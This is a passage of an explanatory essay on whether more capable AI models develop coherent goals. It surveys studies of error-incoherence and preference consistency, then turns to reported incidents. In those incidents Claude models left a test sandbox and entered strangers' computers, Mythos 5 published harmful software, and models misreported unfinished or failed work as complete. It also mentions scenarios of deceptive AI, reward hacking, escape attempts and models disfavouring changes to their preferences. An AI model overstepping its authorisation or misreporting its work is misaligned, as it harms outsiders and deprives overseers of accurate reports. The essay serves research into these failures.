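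In the experiment that came closest to changing the length directly, the researchers used the models' settings to allow more reasoning. Accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that a larger allowance helps a model go back and correct itself. This suggests that giving a model more time to think doesn't generally make its errors less consistent, even though its answers are less consistent when it happens to reason at length.

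### Why a nearly perfect model can score high

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* also objects to the measure itself. It describes a hypothetical model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which is almost never wrong yet has an error-incoherence above 0.999. It questions why this score should suggest that the model won't coherently pursue goals of its own. Conversely, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question scores 0, which is perfectly coherent by this measure.

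Replying under the essay, Sohl-Dickstein accepts the point about the broken model. He thinks having the nearly perfect one would be "a much better position to be in", because if it pursued a goal it wasn't trained for, that goal would vary from one run to the next and over time. This is reassuring only if the measured errors include the ones that matter. A model might make a few random arithmetic errors and also have a harmful goal that arithmetic problems never reveal.

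A measure of ordinary reliability behaves quite differently. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran AI agents several times on the same tasks and scored the consistency of their results as the average of

$$(2s - 1)^2$$

where *s* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. If its success rate on a task rises from 90 to 99 percent, its consistency rises from 0.64 to 0.96. Its error-incoherence, calculated as for a single unit test, rises from 0.9 to 0.99. The same improvement makes the agent look much more consistent by one measure and slightly less coherent by the other.

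The first kind of measure is therefore the relevant one for judging whether capable systems behave predictably. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two sets of tasks. Their measure of overall reliability combined consistency, robustness to faults and rewording, and how well an agent's stated confidence matched its results. Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy improved much more. The hot mess theory might instead lead one to expect reliability to fall as models become more capable.

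Variation isn't always a fault, either. Another commenter on the critical essay points out that the best strategy in many games is to act at random. In rock, paper, scissors, a good player chooses each move a third of the time, in no set order, because an opponent could exploit any pattern. This matters little for exam questions with one right answer, but more for the open-ended safety questions, where two different answers might both be fine. For those questions, Hägele and colleagues could measure only how much the answers differed in meaning.

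### The change of name and the revised blog post

Much of the dispute was about the word "incoherence". The original paper used it for the share of error due to variance, while readers who knew the arguments about superintelligence took it to mean inconsistent goals. One of the researchers said in reply to the critical essay that the name had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

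The critic was harsher about the accompanying blog post, which originally claimed that "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence". Sohl-Dickstein apologized for the post and said the team had put it together much more hastily than the paper. In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues write only that larger models don't reliably have lower error-incoherence, and describe their results as "a piece of evidence" about how future AI might fail. They added that their method can't reveal much about open-ended goals or hidden objectives, because it needs a known right answer.

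The critic had complained that the paper's summary stressed the settings in which larger models did worse. In Gemma 3's results, for example, error-incoherence fell with size for four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly for the hardest. Sohl-Dickstein defended the paper, replying that incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two of the three settings it presents side by side. Those two are the 2023 survey, which had only a handful of judges, and the toy optimizer. Results were mixed in the third setting, which deserves the most weight because it used real language models.

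The two sides also disagree about how easily AI could become a coherent optimizer. Hägele and colleagues argue that language models are dynamical systems, which move from state to state according to some rule, and that almost no possible dynamical systems optimize a fixed goal. The critic answers that almost none of them write grammatical English either, yet training produces models that do. Sohl-Dickstein agrees and says his point is that engineers have to work for every useful property. AI companies do work hard to make systems that finish long and difficult projects, but he thinks this reduces the total error without much affecting whether the remaining errors are systematic or random.

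### What the paper shows about coherent goals

A commenter who defended the paper gave the best reason to think it bears on the pessimist's argument. An AI that was an excellent planner with the wrong goal would know the best way to reach that goal and would usually take it, so its failures would be consistent. If very capable systems instead turned out to fail mostly at random, that would be some evidence against the fear that they will become skilled planners before they acquire the right goals.

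This reasoning applies only to situations that give the AI a chance to pursue its goal. A student who plans to rob a bank will still make ordinary mistakes on a chemistry exam, and nobody could learn about the plan from the pattern of wrong answers. Most of the tests in the paper are closer to the chemistry exam, because they give the AI little chance to pursue such a goal.

The same difficulty arises with an AI that behaves well until it can safely do otherwise. Sohl-Dickstein says that such an AI would show up as biased, since it would consistently bring about an outcome its makers didn't want. That is true once the AI stops behaving well, but during testing it gives the answers researchers want, and its only errors may be random. The critic therefore expects it to look harmless and "incoherent" throughout testing.

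The paper also does not test whether a model's preferences are coherent in the strict sense, which researchers study by asking models to choose between outcomes. An AI could give thirty different wrong answers to a physics question and still choose left-hand gloves over right-hand ones every time.

The results count against the idea that making a model larger is enough to make its remaining mistakes systematic. They also suggest that when the models of 2025 failed at long tasks with a clear target, they were often not pursuing some other fixed target. This is useful evidence about those models but weak evidence about a superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein trusts measured trends more than thought experiments as a guide to such systems, because trends in the performance of small models have often held for much larger ones. But on hard questions, the trend with model size was too noisy to extrapolate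 far.

The paper also describes a case in which a more capable model's errors would become more coherent. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts:

$$\text{bias} = \text{bias}_{\text{mesa}} + \text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$$

The first part, bias_mesa, is the model's average departure from the objective it trained on, and the second, bias_spec, is the difference between that objective and what its makers wanted. Hägele and colleagues believe that bias_spec was negligible in their experiments, where the right answers were known. Greater capability should shrink bias_mesa and the variance, but it can't correct an objective that was wrong to begin with. If bias_spec stays at 0.5, bias_mesa is 0 and the variance falls from 1 to 0.01, the error-incoherence falls from 0.8 to about 0.04. A factory AI whose makers rewarded it for output alone would therefore fill the warehouses more dependably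 as it improved. Hägele and colleagues draw a similar lesson, and recommend more research on badly chosen objectives and on reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

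## Whether language models' preferences become more consistent as capability grows

Researchers study a model's preferences by making it choose between options, because the pattern of its errors reveals little about what it prefers. If the pessimistic inference is right, more capable models should make choices that come closer to fitting a single ranking and, beyond that, a single utility function.

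### Fitting one utility function

The best-known evidence that language models' preferences become more consistent as capability grows comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers drew pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked 23 language models which outcome in each pair they would prefer, and the models had to answer with a single letter, A or B. The researchers usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options, which let them estimate how likely a model was to pick one outcome over the other.

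The researchers also counted circular preferences, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, the horse to a parrot, and the parrot to the kayak. A model that chose at random between each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three options, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. Cycles became rarer as models grew, and the rate was below 1 percent in the largest models.

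Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a utility function to each model's choices. They gave every outcome an average utility *m* and a spread *s* (its standard deviation), which allows for some wavering. The model's predicted chance of picking outcome 1 over outcome 2 is then

$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

with the same bell-curve function Φ as in the calculations about IQ. If the two averages are equal, the chance is 50 percent, and it approaches certainty as they move apart. These functions predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. The larger models also came closer to expected utility. When the researchers offered a gamble, such as a 50 percent chance of $100, the utility of the gamble was nearer to the average utility of its possible results.

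Cycles became rarer partly because the larger models in the study were more decisive. Suppose a model has a perfectly consistent ranking but picks the option it ranks higher only 90 percent of the time. Its answers will form a cycle in 9 percent of groups of three options. If it picks the higher option 99 percent of the time, the figure drops to 1 percent, although the ranking is the same. The cycle rate alone therefore doesn't measure how much the larger models' rankings improved.

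### Choosing a task and then doing it

People often say they would choose one thing and then choose another when the choice has consequences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore made 20 models act on their choices. In one experiment, a model saw two questions like those on Quora, named the one it preferred, and answered it. In another, it chose between two professional tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's set of realistic work assignments, and started on the one it chose. The researchers cut the work off after a few hundred words, but the models didn't know they would.

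On the questions, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the cycle rate (on a logarithmic scale). The direction was the same when the researchers measured capability by other test scores or replaced it with the models' release dates. Cycles also became rarer with capability on the work tasks, but that result depended heavily on models with a strong position bias, a tendency to pick whichever option comes first or whichever comes second. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, favored whichever work task came first by the equivalent of 257 to 1.

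Position bias produces cycles because the researchers put the options in random order. A model that always picks the first option will choose the kayak over the horse if the kayak comes first. Its choices are therefore as random as coin tosses, and a quarter of its groups of three will be cycles. When Wang and colleagues removed the models whose bias was about 3 to 1 or stronger, the correlation on the questions weakened only to −0.60. On the work tasks it was −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

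Only 13 models remained in that last comparison, so the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, running from about −0.70 to 0.35. The results on the work tasks therefore neither confirm the trend nor rule out a strong one.

Wang and colleagues think the unfiltered results are more representative, because intransitive choices are incoherent whatever causes them. That is right as a description of behavior. If the factory AI always accepted the first quote it read, suppliers could exploit it by submitting their quotes early. But the pessimist expects capable systems to acquire a consistent set of goals, and a model can stop favoring the first option without acquiring one.

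The trend may also have more to do with reasoning than with general capability. On the work tasks, position bias averaged the equivalent of about 11 to 1 among models that answered without reasoning first, and less than 2 to 1 among the others. The six least capable models all answered without reasoning, and the six most capable could all reason first.

### Strengthening one of the options

A utility function that fits a fixed list of choices may fail when the options change slightly. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested this by making options gradually better. Suppose a model prefers an ordinary apartment to a horse. It should still prefer the apartment if the apartment gets a better view. If it picks the horse instead, its preferences form a cycle, because it also prefers the better apartment to the ordinary one. A list without the better apartment would not reveal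 this cycle.

The researchers took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, to form a ladder with seven steps. After checks by people and by another model, 100 ladders remained. The models then compared every step with the same 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each, with each option coming first in half of the trials. If $p_1$ is the share of trials in which the model chose the lowest step over a particular statement, and $p_7$ the share for the highest, a consistent model should satisfy

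$$p_1 \le p_2 \le \dots \le p_7$$

Shares of 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90 percent would pass. If the fifth share were 45 percent instead of 65, the ladder would fail against that statement, because the model would have chosen the fifth step less often than the fourth, which is slightly worse.

On average, the models passed 59.5 percent of these comparisons. The table gives the pass rates for the models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning.

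| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

GPT-5.4 Mini was more consistent than the larger GPT-5.4 in both conditions, and the smallest version with reasoning was more consistent than the largest without it. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that consistency does not emerge from capability and that reasoning matters more than size. They suggest that distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, might make the small model more consistent than the larger one, but they haven't tested this.

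The evidence for the general conclusion is weaker than the comparison within the GPT-5.4 family suggests. Reasoning greatly helped all three GPT-5.4 models, but it barely helped Nemotron and made GLM-4.5 worse. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the most capable models in the study, scored highest. The results do show that a larger model isn't always more consistent than a smaller one in the same family.

When GPT-5.4 compared two steps of the same ladder directly, it chose the better one about 99 percent of the time, so the failures were not due to confusion about which step was better. Its choices contradicted that order only when it compared each step separately with something else, much as people commit the conjunction fallacy more easily when they see only one of the two statements.

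A single dip on a ladder counts as a failure, so the pass rates make the models look more erratic than they are. If each of the six moves up a ladder independently had about an 8 percent chance of producing a dip, a model would pass roughly 60 percent of the time. Most of the curves rose almost steadily.

The test is also lenient in that a flat curve passes. A model that always answered "A" would choose the ladder's option in exactly half of the trials at every step and get a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.6's average curves were flat, and with reasoning only 58 percent of its individual curves showed a statistically clear upward trend, compared with 77 percent for all the models. Some of its lead may therefore come from lopsided comparisons, in which no improvement to the apartment could have changed the answer. Reasoning made clear upward trends less common in all three GPT-5.4 models too,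 so part of their gain may have the same explanation.

### Why the results differ

Mazeika and colleagues studied models with between half a billion and 405 billion parameters, all from 2024 or earlier, while most of the models in the ladder study are newer and much closer to one another in ability. Both sets of results could be right if consistency rises steeply among weak models and then levels off.

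The comparisons also differ in difficulty. An asteroid strike is so much worse than a free kayak that even a crude ranking will put them in the right order. Neighboring steps on a ladder are close in value, so a small variation in how the model judges them is enough to reverse their order.

Position bias affects each test differently. It produces cycles in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, but does no harm on the ladders. Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders of the options, so a model that always answers "A" appears indifferent. They argue that such answers do indicate indifference, since a model forced to choose between equally good options still has to give an answer. In support of this, they found that utility functions fitted much better after averaging.

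But averaging can make a model look more consistent than it is. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, had five models judge which of two moral violations was worse, such as an act of disloyalty or an act of unfairness. The researchers used six sets of examples of differing severity and tested each set with the options in both orders. In 36 of the 60 resulting tests, a model's majority choices fitted some ranking. In only 8 did the model follow a ranking at least 90 percent of the time, and 6 of those 8 were from GPT-5.2. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases.

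When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all twelve tests, four of the five models appeared to have a stable moral ranking, and the four rankings were very similar. For three of those models, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual tests. The models had to answer without reasoning first, so the results may overstate how unstable their rankings are in ordinary use. Even so, a good fit after averaging is weak evidence that a model applies the same ranking each time.

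Averaging can also make preferences look cyclical when they aren't. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reports a cycle in the answers of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. Asked whom a runaway car should hit, the model tended to choose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but it strongly favored hitting the old woman over the athlete. In nearly all of the models and tasks tested, random variation around a single ranking couldn't explain such patterns, even when the wording and the order of the options were held constant.

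Their explanation resembles the example of the company board, where each of the three directors has consistent preferences but their combined votes form a cycle. Likewise, a model that switched among three consistent rankings from one answer to the next could produce a cycle on average. Statistical models that allowed for several rankings often predicted the answers better than those that allowed only one. The number of rankings needed varied by subject. Gemma 4 31B needed only one for the moral dilemmas but about three for judging jokes.

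If this explanation is right, an AI's preferences could be fairly consistent within a task but differ between tasks. That would depend on whether the AI keeps the same ranking throughout a task, which single questions about pairs of options can't reveal.

### Decisions under uncertainty

Ranking outcomes is easier than maximizing expected utility, which also requires an agent to combine its preferences with its beliefs. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tested this with medical cases. A model estimated the probability *p* that a patient had a disease. Separately, it decided whether to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision. If it minimizes expected cost, it compares

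$$(1-p)\,c_{FP}, \qquad p\,c_{FN}, \qquad c_{\text{defer}}$$

which are the expected costs of diagnosing the disease, ruling it out, and deferring. Here $c_{FP}$ is the cost of a false alarm and $c_{FN}$ the cost of missing a real case. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed case 4 and deferring 0.5. At a probability of 30 percent, the three expected costs are 0.7, 1.2 and 0.5, so the model should defer. At 60 percent they are 0.4, 2.4 and 0.5, so it should diagnose the disease.

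The researchers worked out which costs best explained each model's decisions, then checked what share of the decisions those costs implied. The share ranged from 61 percent for Llama 4 Scout to 82 percent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. GPT-5 with high reasoning scored 75 percent, so more reasoning didn't help here. These scores may overstate the models' consistency, because some models deferred almost every time in certain settings, and a policy that hardly varies is easy to fit.

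When Yamin and colleagues included the model's own probability estimate in the question, consistency rose to between 85 and 100 percent. The models could combine a belief with a set of costs when the question included the belief, but often didn't do so otherwise. They were much less accurate in describing their own priorities, and the costs they said they used matched only 24 to 60 percent of their decisions.

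This is closer to what the pessimist predicts than a test for cycles is, and the models fell short of it. However, the study wasn't designed to measure how results change with capability, and researchers have since had stronger models to test.

### Training models to be consistent

Future models may become more consistent because developers train them to be. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, describe two kinds of training that have this effect. One teaches a model to track its own reliability, for example by rewarding it for admitting uncertainty instead of guessing. The other teaches it to behave the same way when two prompts differ only in an irrelevant detail. Developers also train models to keep a stable character. Jhaveri and colleagues expect longer tasks to increase the pressure for consistency, since an agent that works for days has to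 respond sensibly to setbacks and be predictable to the other agents working with it.

Much of this work is intended to improve safety. Ajayi and colleagues argue that nobody can trust an AI whose behavior in one situation doesn't help predict its behavior in the next, and they propose using ladder tests as a reward in training. If developers did this, models would pass more ladders even if greater capability alone would not have had that effect.

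The training that follows a model's initial learning from text may matter a great deal. GLM-4.5 passed 10 percent of the ladder comparisons before this training and 79.5 percent afterward, without reasoning. Part of this gap probably comes from the measurement, because Ajayi and colleagues used the model's exact probabilities for the earlier version. These almost never tie, so even a tiny dip counted as a failure.

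The training is far from complete. Jhaveri and colleagues note that models' characters still drift during long conversations, and that the further a model drifts, the more likely it is to comply with harmful requests. They also cite evidence that consistency training can reinforce harmful traits as well as good ones.

If training is the main cause of consistency, pessimists may turn out to be right that advanced AI will be coherent, but capability won't be the reason. They would then need to show that developers will make AI consistent in the wrong ways. A factory AI that always asked the owners before a major purchase, however anyone worded its instructions, would be both more consistent and safer than one that sometimes didn't.

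### From a consistent ranking to a long-range goal

An AI could rank all 500 outcomes on Mazeika and colleagues' list without a cycle and still have no overriding goal. It might prefer apartments to horses and falling poverty to both, as many people do. The maximizer in pessimists' arguments must also choose its actions by its ranking and keep doing so over long projects.

Mazeika and colleagues tested the first of these requirements with open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60 percent of the time. That share rose with capability, which supports the pessimist, but a strict maximizer would always name that option.

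The results on time preference give the pessimist less support than they may seem to. The researchers offered models $1,000 now or a larger sum later, and found that the more capable ones discounted the future hyperbolically, valuing a payment *n* months away in proportion to 1/(1 + *kn*) for some constant *k*. Mazeika and colleagues stress that such a curve gives considerable weight to the distant future. But it can also make an agent abandon its own plans. If *k* is 0.1, $1,000 in twelve months is worth $455 today and $1,080 in thirteen months is worth $470, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum. A year later, the $1,080 is still a month away and worth only $982, so the agent takes the $1,000. The experiment didn't test for such reversals, but a model that applied the same curve at every date would make them.

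As pessimists predict, the larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their own preferences, especially strong ones, had changed. Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that present models actively resist such changes. Larger models also tended to rate outcomes lower the more coercive power they would give an AI.

Ratings like these may have little influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) offered models outcomes the models had ranked highly in return for better work. According to Wang and colleagues, the offers had no reliable effect. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices in a test are not evidence that the preferences motivate the model anywhere else.

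Wang and colleagues also let their 20 models choose what to do for up to ten turns, with a computer terminal and web access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. The more capable models spread their efforts over more topics in a session, whereas an agent with one overriding goal would probably concentrate on it. However, ten turns leave little room for a long-range plan, and a model with a secret goal might not reveal it in a test.

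## Good and bad judgment in the most capable models

A model with perfectly consistent preferences could still have poor judgment. The optimist's case depends on capable systems weighing evidence well and stopping or asking when they should. Events in 2026 tested both. AI forecasters matched professional human forecasters, but several leading models broke into real organizations' computers to finish a test.

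### Judgment about facts

The forecasting website Metaculus holds contests in which professional forecasters and AI programs (bots) give probabilities for events in the near future, such as whether a company will file to go public by March. A forecaster's record means little by itself. As Scott Alexander explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions were all like whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Metaculus therefore scores teams against each other on the same questions. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

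$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{professionals}}}\right)$$

where each *p* is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened. Suppose the bots say 80 percent and the professionals say 70. If the event happens, the bots gain 13 points, and if it doesn't, they lose 41. When the true chance is 70 percent, the bots' overconfidence costs them about 3 points a question on average. The way to score well is to be exactly as confident as the evidence justifies.

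According to Metaculus's analysis of the spring 2026 contest, ten professional forecasters with excellent records had three days for each question. The bots had only the last hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. The bot team consisted of the ten bots that had done best on a separate set of questions.

In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team averaged −20.0, as if it had given the actual outcome 18 percent less probability than the professionals did on every question. By spring 2026 the average was −1.25. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the summer. If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually, down from nine in the spring.

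A second benchmark gave a similar result in July, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. (Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records.) Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that an AI that leans on market prices will move whenever the market does, even when the market is overreacting to the news. Such an AI relies on the crowd's judgment, which can be beaten. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that the company's forecasters did better than the betting market Polymarket on 16 races in November. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) thinks AI now equals or beats the best humans on ordinary questions, but that conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect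 the chance of a stock market crash, remain a challenge.

This is good evidence for part of the optimist's view. More capable models do seem to hold better-calibrated beliefs. Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots in the spring contest. The bots in each pair differed only in how much they reasoned, and the one that reasoned more won every time. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) dropped his doubts about AI forecasting partly because models had begun to solve important open problems in mathematics.

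But a forecasting contest gives the bots the question, and sometimes good advice as well. Metaculus instructs its own bots to describe what will happen if nothing changes, then to imagine one way the answer could turn out to be yes and one way it could be no. A forecasting bot also isn't in the middle of a task that an unwelcome answer would interrupt.

### Judgment about conduct

Mathematical problems also come with a clear question, and a computer can check the answer. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Live Science reported that month, in "Why would you ruin your career?", that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. Seven weeks before publishing the solution, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world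 incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions that disclosure and reports similar incidents with Claude models. On September 9, Anthropic published a much more detailed assessment, which added a fourth incident.

In each incident, Claude was doing a security exercise that involved breaking into a practice computer to find hidden text. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The models worked for 10 to 34 hours and got into outsiders' computers.

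The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms inspecting new software. Early on, the model wrote that one website's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet" and that going ahead on the real internet would not be okay. One step later, it was fairly confident that everything was simulated. When the security firms' scanners installed its software, it mistook them for scripted actors in the exercise.

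The model was able to interpret this evidence. When Anthropic showed the same computer outputs, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged that 79 percent came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labeled only about 1 percent as real.

The model also grew more certain over time that its target wasn't real. Anthropic inserted questions at many points in the record to see what the model would have answered. Just after committing to the plan, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88 percent of its answers. By the time it published the software, it did so in almost none. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5 percent. When asked why it was proceeding in that case, it lowered its estimate to 1 or 2 percent.

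Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and it calls the conduct reckless because the model was willing to cause harm in narrow pursuit of its task. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real, and its plan included steps that were unlikely to be part of any exercise, such as searching for cryptocurrency. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because Claude kept saying it was in a simulation. The company now thinks it relied too heavily on Claude's statements as evidence of what Claude believed.

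The other models went wrong in different ways. An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, did run tests, but concluded it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It stopped when it recognized the name of a real company. That may have been luck, because when Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped only 5.5 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company, but assumed the exercise covered that company because its name was almost the same as the fictional one's. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its impossible task, but the command to quit was broken, and the model then entered a stranger's machine.

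Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the exercise in any of these cases. Such conduct can also occur without a configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions online.

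### Poor judgment or a drive to finish

If a model has simply misread its situation, correcting the mistake should change what it does. The correction should matter less if training has given the model a drive to finish its task, because it will look for another way to continue. Anthropic's researchers could test this by replaying the incidents from intermediate points and changing the evidence.

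| Model | What the researchers added | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was real | Kept interacting with the company's site about as often (67% of replays, compared with 69%) |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | Did so in 23% of replays, nearly always just reading |
| Mythos 5 | Strong hints that the system was real | Said so far more often (88%, up from 11%) but acted about as often |
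| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the system was real | Dropped the original plan every time, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays |
| Internal research model | Permission to give up without penalty, just after its target disappeared | Gave up every time |

Opus 4.7 looks like a case of poor judgment. It acted on an unchecked assumption about permission, and it mostly behaved once it learned that the assumption was false. Mythos 5 looks more like a case of drive, since strong hints changed its statements but not its actions. The drive had limits, though, because a flat statement stopped the original plan, and the internal model readily quit when someone offered it a respectable way to do so.

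A drive can also work by distorting judgment. Anthropic tried reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40 percent of the time after three more steps of its own work. It understood the rule equally well in both cases, but its own recent activity seems to have outweighed the rule.

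Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* suggests where such a drive might come from. It describes "apparent-success-seeking", a tendency to try to look successful, at the expense of other aims if necessary. The evidence is mostly one researcher's experience of using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long tasks that were hard to check. When asked to convert a program to a new design, Opus 4.5 added new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones, and presented this as preserving compatibility. When the researcher asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't. Another time, a model ran a setup script, which failed, and reported that the job was done.

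Redwood Research suspects that these models have a jumble of learned habits, supported by motivated reasoning, rather than a coherent hidden goal. It suspects the habits arose because training rewards work that looks good to the grader. The same kind of training could plausibly explain both why Redwood's models stopped too early and why Mythos 5 wouldn't stop at all. It could teach a model to bluff when a polished report can pass for finished work. A security exercise is easier to grade, because the model either produces the hidden text or doesn't, so training on such tasks could teach it to persist recklessly instead.

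The direction of the mistakes also helps distinguish carelessness from a trained drive. A merely careless worker will sometimes undersell good work, or stop because of an imaginary obstacle when the job is nearly done. In Redwood Research's account, the errors nearly always make the model's work look better, and in the incidents they nearly always let the task continue. This pattern points more to a trained drive, though Redwood admits that in many of its examples it can't tell how much is misalignment and how much is lack of ability.

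Redwood Research gives a 70 percent chance that the problem will be much smaller within a year on tasks like those it describes, but thinks the problem will very likely persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what good work is. If models keep improving at everything graders can check but still oversell the rest of their work, lack of ability will be a poor explanation for the overselling.

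Either explanation weakens the optimistic inference. Good judgment includes knowing when to stop, so a drive that prevents a model from stopping is a failure of judgment whatever caused it. The fresh copies of Mythos 5 showed that the models were able to judge well, but the inference also depends on capability ensuring that they use that ability.

### Newer models and their training

To compare models, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could not be solved within the permitted limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In tests that tempted models to break out of an enclosed environment, Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 percent and Mythos 5.1 in none.

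These rates are hard to interpret. The program that ran the exercise was trying to provoke bad behavior, and the newer models did serious harm only after correctly saying that their surroundings were simulated. Redwood Research also warns that fixed tests can make newer models look better than they are, because models misbehave most near the limits of their abilities. That concern applies less here because the exercise was impossible at any level of skill.

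Capability alone doesn't explain the pattern. On the same exercise, the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did serious harm in 21 and 22 percent of runs, less than either of the newer models. A weaker model might also do less harm because it fails to find a way to do it. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had described Claude Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model so far and much more capable than any before it. Mythos 5's reasoning was then more biased than Mythos Preview's, and Mythos 5.1's was less biased than either.

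An Anthropic experiment gives more direct evidence that training matters. Anthropic took a half-trained version of Mythos 5 and trained one copy with extra tasks meant to teach appropriate limits. Some of these tasks were impossible, and the model earned a reward only by accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the half-trained version averaged 5.2, the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, and the copy with the extra tasks averaged 2.8. The copy and the released model both came from the same half-trained version, so a difference in capability is unlikely to explain the gap between them.

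Anthropic had left an early set of these tasks out of the released model, partly because it feared they made models lazy. It had also penalized that version for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the result much more usable. The company now thinks leaving the tasks out was a mistake.

Training can also make a model's judgment worse. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged it to cheat for reward, and that version carried out a simulated attack on an outside company in 38 percent of runs. None of the eight ordinary models tested did so. Still, Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning of Mythos 5. Mild forms of it appeared in roughly 2 to 4 percent of training episodes for recent models, and did not become more common as training went on.

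Capability probably had more effect on how much damage followed. Mythos 5 took well over a thousand steps to get its software published, and a weaker model with the same drive might well have failed.

### Knowing the limits of one's own thinking

In *Imagining and building wise machines* (2024), Johnson, Karimi and colleagues argue that AI has become smarter without becoming correspondingly wiser. They think it mainly lacks metacognition, the ability to monitor and manage one's own thinking, which includes knowing its limits. They give the example of a world-class cardiologist who consults a much more junior colleague because she realizes he knows more about a patient's history.

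People facing a hard problem in life rely on rules of thumb and on stories about how events might unfold, and these often conflict. Daphne, for example, could follow "trust your judgment" or "trust knowledgeable experts". People use metacognition to find missing information, choose between conflicting strategies and check whether the result makes sense. Johnson and colleagues suggest training AI systems to do this and testing whether they can. In the version published in 2026, they grant that language models already have rudimentary metacognition, and that asking a model "could you be wrong?" leads it to consider possible errors.

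Their proposal fits the Mythos 5 incident closely. The model didn't look for the information it most needed, which was whether its surroundings were real. It put finishing the exercise ahead of not harming strangers. When its plan led it to look for money to pay for a phone number, it didn't conclude that the plan had gone wrong.

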